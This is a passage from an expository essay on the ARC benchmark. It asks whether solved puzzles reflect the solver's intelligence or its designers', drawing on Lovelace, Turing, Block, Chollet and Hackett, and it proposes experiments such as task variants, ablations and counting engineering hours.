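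Tycho leaves even more of the form to the model. The model must write a Python program with four functions, which set up a level, apply a move, draw the result and decide whether the level is over, but it chooses how to represent everything else. In one game, the model reduced the 64 by 64 screen to a map of 9 by 13 rooms, left out the display of remaining moves, and searched the map for a route. It found a 13-move plan that removed a hazard on the way to the exit, and the plan worked.

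A program can also describe a game's moves correctly without capturing its goal. Lehmann and colleagues compared a version of Tycho that automatically repaired its program after every wrong prediction with one that let the model decide when to ask for help. The first predicted 88% of the tested moves correctly and the second only 16%, yet the second scored higher, at 88.49 compared with 83.07. In one game, the second version's program matched every move observed so far, but no level had ended yet, so the model had to guess the goal. It made long plans for several wrong goals and used 314 actions without completing a level. With automatic repairs, the same model completed all eight levels.

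## Whose intelligence is it? The arguments

People designed Tycho's repair procedure, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the program that won the eight levels. Whether the people or the model deserve the credit depends partly on what counts as a system's own work, which people have argued about since before computers existed.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If the same is true of ARC solvers, all the credit for a solved puzzle belongs to whoever programmed the solver.

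In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace. He thought she had no reason, from the machines she knew, to expect a machine to think for itself. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, which can imitate any other digital machine if it has enough memory and speed. So if any digital computer can think for itself, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could have done so with the right program.

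Another version of the objection is that a machine never does anything new. Turing doubted that people could be sure their own work was new, since it may have grown from a seed that a teacher planted. He also reported that machines often surprised him. In his view, people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, which would mean there is no merit in working out consequences.

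Wind knew all 142 variants of his operations, but he could not see at a glance which of 409 million chains would solve a puzzle, so his program worked that out. But the surprise a result causes is a poor measure of how much the machine contributed. People can rarely predict what a pocket calculator will give for a long multiplication, yet they don't credit it with discovering how to multiply.

Turing had a better reply, based on learning. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, so it would be strange to say it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This reply fits GPT-6 Astra, which invented its own shorthand for unpublished games, much better than it fits Wind's program.

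He also compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it. ARC developers do this when they study a solver's failures. The comparison therefore also gives the critics some support, because it is the experimenter's intelligence that speeds up the process.

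### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without any intelligence. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so Block imagines a large team listing every one in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. It does the same after each new sentence, matching the whole conversation so far.

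Nobody could build this machine in practice. If the person typing could choose among 1,000 sentences on each of 50 turns, the team would have to prepare for 1,000⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of remarks. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. He is arguing against the view that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever one says is intelligent. The machine has that ability, but he concludes that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers".

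He adds a more practical example. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other.

If Block is right, two systems could give the same answers to every ARC task and still differ in intelligence, so we have to know how they produced those answers to judge how intelligent they are. But Block's machine works only because people have already thought of every reply. A program that stores Hodel's 400 solutions would be a small machine of this type, but a program that solves private tasks can't be just a list of answers its designers thought of.

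### Chollet on process and product

Chollet holds that intelligence lies in the process and not in its product, which extends the argument from stored answers to programs with real skill. He considers a program that encodes an engineer's solution no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He gives the same answer to people who complain that critics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it.

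Chollet's formal definitions separate process from product. An "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which then does the task. In Wind's entry, the skill program is a chain such as "erase grey, crop, flip", and the search that finds it is the intelligent system, though it has little intelligence. Wind's own thinking produced that search. Chollet's argument therefore doesn't give Wind all the credit, because any credit for getting from the examples to the chain belongs to the search.

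### People also start with knowledge

Evolution has given people reflexes, a sense of objects and space, and ways of learning. If people may use these on a test, it seems unfair to penalize a program for what its designers supplied.

Chollet agrees that learning is impossible without prior assumptions. The objection is therefore a good reason to let programs have Core Knowledge, as ARC does, but not anything more.

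Evolution also could not have prepared people for ARC. Chollet points out that evolution passes on very little information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time and affect survival. Solid objects meet those conditions, unlike repeated rows of coloured cells. Wind, by contrast, could study the public tasks and write an operation for such rows.

This reply works less well for adults, who have had years of practice with screens, games and school exercises. Chollet kept words and arrows out of the tasks, but adults still brought that practice to the test, although nobody had designed it to raise their ARC scores.

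### Where Core Knowledge ends

Both sides' arguments depend on distinguishing Core Knowledge from knowledge of ARC. The table lists five things that designers have built into solvers or their training data.

| Built-in knowledge | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| An object remains the same object when it moves | ARGA | The world |
| A task still makes sense if all its grids are mirrored | HRM | Many kinds of grid puzzle |
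| Rows that repeat an earlier row can be deleted | Wind's program | Some possible grid puzzles |
| Answers almost never contain a new colour | CompressARC | ARC |
| The answer is never an unchanged copy of the test input | Greenblatt's system | ARC |

The facts about new colours and unchanged copies reflect what ARC's makers chose to draw, and nobody could deduce them from understanding objects and space. Deleting repeated rows is harder to classify, because anyone can understand the idea but few people would prepare for it unless they had seen such puzzles.

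Chollet's distinction between knowledge and ways of learning does not settle such cases. He says the human ability to navigate in two dimensions could count as either. He also says that psychologists have not settled which notions are innate, and that ARC may not capture them well. His own list for ARC goes rather far, since it includes a diagonal line bouncing off a red obstacle as an example of contact between objects.

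Chollet recommended that researchers begin by writing a language that could express the solution to any ARC task, with Core Knowledge built in. So the objection to Wind has to be that he chose his language's operations by looking at the tasks, not just that he wrote such a language.

The designer's choice of operations carries information even if each operation is acceptable by itself. Suppose Core Knowledge would justify 1,000 grid operations, and a designer has room for 42. Picking the 42 takes about 250 bits of information, compared with the 21 bits that Wind's program needed to pick a chain of three. But the designer chooses only once, while the program has to find a new chain for every task.

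Training makes it harder to separate the solver's intelligence from its designers'. Chollet suggests that a system could learn Core Knowledge from the public training tasks, but it would also learn which rules ARC's makers like. The AI researcher Eric Jang asks whether a system can learn such basic notions from abstract grids, or only from the real world. Jang also asks whether one could translate a hand-designed solver, including its Core Knowledge, into a transformer's weights. If so, the same knowledge could be stored in readable code or in a network, and a rule against hand-written operations would only favour designers who hide that knowledge better.

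A more useful test is whether the designers could have made the same choices without seeing the tasks, since the line can't be drawn precisely from a list of operations. MADIL's designers came closer to meeting this test than Wind did, because they never looked at the public evaluation tasks.

### Treating the whole system as the test-taker

Lehmann and Vahdati treat the complete system as the thing to measure, because a customer who uses a model inside a harness cares about what the two can do together. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Schema earned the 95.35% score, since neither played the games alone.

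Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of the MindsAI team make a similar case for neural networks in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (2025), arguing that poor early results on ARC are not a reason to give up on deep learning. They count both the network and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, as parts of the solver, because both operate when it receives a new task. Together, the two could pick up a new rule even if a network with fixed weights could not.

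Cole and Osman designed their methods for ARC, but nobody guides the optimizer while it works on a hidden task, so it seems right to credit the system with what it learns then. This reasoning doesn't extend to the earlier preparation, because people chose the training puzzles and how to alter them.

Callum Hackett criticizes test-time training in *The biggest mistake in AI research* (2026). The ARChitects' 2024 system adjusted a model for each task and then discarded the adjusted version, so it never built up understanding from one task to the next. That is a real limitation compared with people, but it does not show that the system learned nothing, since a student who forgets a proof after an exam may still have understood it at the time.

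The whole-system view is harder to defend when people keep rebuilding the system. Lehmann and Vahdati argue that if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the harness for every new task, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding, which the engineer then transfers to the system by hand.

A reasonable definition of the solver would include everything that runs without human help and exclude the people who would have to adapt it to other tasks. Under that definition, Schema and Sol together get full credit for what they can do on the public games, but their score does not show how well they would do on tasks that don't suit Schema's procedure.

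### Credit for combining the parts

Perhaps Wind should not get the credit for the chains of functions his program builds, just as someone who compiles a dictionary does not get the credit for poems written with its words. A designer who writes the functions "crop" and "flip" has not solved a hidden task that needs both.

How well this comparison works depends on how much combining the solver still has to do. Choosing 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes up to 1,300 bits. If "let every object fall" is one of 142 variants and solves a task by itself, choosing it takes about seven bits. In that case the designer did nearly all the work in advance, even without knowing that the task would come up. When GPT-4o writes a long Python program, much more of the credit belongs to the model.

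The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. GPT-4o alone solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks, Greenblatt's software would have solved none without a model, and together they solved 50% of a sample. GPT-4o adds 9 percentage points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, an average of 29.5. The software adds nothing if it comes first and 41 points if it comes second, an average of 20.5.

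These numbers are only illustrative, because the two tests used different numbers of tasks and attempts. They also divide up a score rather than intelligence, since GPT-4o's 29.5 points include any contribution from its trainers and from everyone who wrote the programs it learned from.

### Every trained model has designers

Block considered an objection to his own argument: if designers deserve the credit for whatever their systems do, no machine could ever be intelligent, because people made all of them. He replied that people might one day build general ways of learning and solving problems into a machine. The intelligence would then be the machine's own, "just as our intelligence is no less ours" for being largely our parents' work.

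The conversation machine is different because any clever pun it prints is one that a particular programmer thought of. Block's reply gives a usable test, which is to ask whether a person or some other system had already worked out the answer or one almost like it. That is true of Hodel's stored solutions but not of a new chain found by Wind's program, although Wind had worked out the parts.

The test is harder to apply to a model trained on millions of generated puzzles. No person has thought about most of those puzzles, but the model may have practised on one nearly the same as a hidden task. If it then repeats what it learned there, its performance resembles Jones's chess, even though the original solver was an earlier version of the same model. Block says that real intelligence needs "richness" of information processing, but concedes that he can't say much about what that means. His argument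 rules out pure lookup as intelligence but doesn't settle the cases in between.

Hackett accepts much of the conclusion that this objection treats as absurd. Hackett describes a chess computer as a human playing chess from a distance, and compares training with rewards to breeding animals. On this view, the intelligence in the result is the breeder's, because the breeder decides what the animals should be like.

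This principle has an odd consequence for people. Hackett says that when a child learns a first language, the intelligence belongs to evolution, because the child learns it without effort, and that only an adult who works at a second language shows their own intelligence. Many readers would doubt the principle for this reason, since the child learns words and sentences that evolution could not have supplied.

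### A critic of Chollet's definition

Hackett also rejects the idea that intelligence is efficient learning. On this view, someone who quickly learns to do what an examiner wants has only specialized efficiently. An intelligent being has its own goals and changes its behaviour to keep pursuing them when circumstances change. ARC sets the goal in advance, so it can't test for this kind of intelligence.

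People also take intelligence tests whose goals somebody else has set, and we still learn something about them from the results. Hackett would answer that such tests work only because nobody builds people to pass them. That is a good point about Goodhart's law, but it supports controlling for preparation, which Chollet also wants. The demand for independent goals concerns a different property, since a system could be very good at solving unfamiliar problems for other people without having any aims of its own.

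In another argument, which is more troubling for ARC, Hackett accepts Chollet's definition. Developers need some idea of what a test contains to build anything for it, but whatever they know also helps them guess the hidden tasks. Hackett thinks there is no principled way to separate harmless from harmful information.

Hackett would also count a task as one the developer had already met if the developer had correctly guessed it in advance. Wind made guesses of this kind when he wrote operations for concepts he thought might come up. Hackett goes further and says that a developer who uses a language model shares in all the information about puzzles and tests encoded in the model. By that standard, hardly any ARC task is new to the developer of a modern system.

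The only completely safe test would then be one whose contents nobody ever describes, and Hackett admits that no developer could reasonably build a system for such a test. But a test can be informative without being completely safe, because designers who know only that it will contain "games with hidden rules" can prepare far less than designers who have 25 of the games.

### Changing the tasks while the system stays fixed

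Experiments could settle part of the dispute. One approach is to freeze a system, including its harness and prompts, and then test it on a different family of tasks. Chollet suggested this for video games in 2019. Developers train a system on one game, and an independent judge then makes related games that the developers have never seen. The new games must differ enough that the best program for the original game would not be the best for them. The score depends on how much practice the system needs to reach a set level in each new game, and on how much that game differs from the original.

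Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose a finer version, in which each task gets two types of variant. Some keep the underlying rule and change the surface, and others change the rule and keep as much of the surface as possible. For the falling-cell task, the variants might look like this (b is blue, r is red, y is yellow):

```
                 input      output
original         b . .      . . .
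                 . . .      . . .
                 . . .      b . .

same rule        . . y      . . .
                 r . .      . . .
                 . . .      r . y

new rule         . . .      b . .
                 . . .      . . .
                 b . .      . . .
```

A system that understands the task should solve the version with new colours and positions, and should notice when the examples show cells rising instead of falling. Both tests are needed because a system that always makes cells fall would pass the first without looking at the examples, and one that changes its answer at every small difference might pass the second by chance. Kim and Kim also want the same computing limits for each version, so that extra attempts aren't mistaken for better understanding.

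In games, a tester can copy a session at a chosen moment and continue each copy differently. In one copy the model is shown a blue block stopping at a grey cell, and in another it is shown something irrelevant. If the model changes its rule about grey cells only in the first copy, it is responding to the evidence and not just trying things until one works.

A good result on a new family of tasks would show that the system's knowledge is not tied to the old family, but not where that knowledge came from, because designers can build in knowledge that is useful for both. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the new tasks may be more difficult or the system may be unable to read the new format. Kim and Kim recommend control tasks for this reason, and warn that such tests cannot identify the mechanism inside a system.

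The system also has to stay unchanged when it is applied to a new kind of problem. Case and Danger applied AlexNot's method to differential equations, which is encouraging, but they built a second version to do so.

### Removing the suspected knowledge

Another way is to remove the part critics suspect and rerun the system. mvakde's network lost almost half its score without its special numbering of cells, so the score depended partly on something the designer had supplied.

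A small drop in score after removing an operation proves less than a large one, because other operations may replace it. For example, flipping a grid top to bottom and then giving it a half-turn has the same effect as flipping it left to right. If one removed only "flip left-right" from a language like Wind's, the search could get the same result with a chain one step longer, and the score might hardly change. The operation would look unimportant even though the program relied on the designer's knowledge of reflections. One would also have to remove every operation that can replace "flip left-right".

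A more informative test would be to remove an operation and check whether the solver can rebuild it from simpler ones. For example, one could remove "let every object fall" but keep "move one cell down" and a way to repeat a step until something blocks it. If the solver then works out falling from the examples, it has done work that the designer previously did for it. If it fails, the designer's operation was not only saving time but also supplying something the solver could not build itself.

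If a solver does badly after part of it is removed, that doesn't show whether the part was Core Knowledge, since a solver without any notion of objects would also do badly. Only the developer could run this test on a large commercial model.

### Counting the human work

One can also record the work people do each time a system moves to a new family of tasks, including the hours they spend, the code and instructions they add, the examples they study, and the versions they reject. Lehmann and Vahdati's argument about engineers suggests checking whether this work shrinks as the system moves to more families.

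Suppose two systems reach equal scores on three new task families. Engineers spend 200, 180 and 190 hours adapting the first system to them, and 200, 20 and 2 hours adapting the second. The scores alone would not show that the second system needs much less of its engineers' work with each new family, while the first needs about as much as before.

Hours are a crude measure, because a skilled designer can put an important idea into one sentence. NVIDIA's 50 lines of instructions for ARC-AGI-3 may be an example. Counting hours can also miss work done earlier. A company that has already trained its model on hexagonal puzzles would need no extra hours when a test includes them.

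When a model adapts its own harness, the adaptation should count as the system's work, as long as nobody steers the model. Evaluators would then need new tasks to check whether the changes help beyond the tasks the model studied, which is what the harness adaptation gap measures.

Freezing the system and counting its designers' changes work best together. An independent group could test the frozen system on an unseen family of tasks, let the designers adapt it while recording every change, and then test both versions on fresh tasks from the same family. The frozen version's score would measure how well the system does without new help from its designers, and the adapted version's improvement over that score would measure how much their further work adds.
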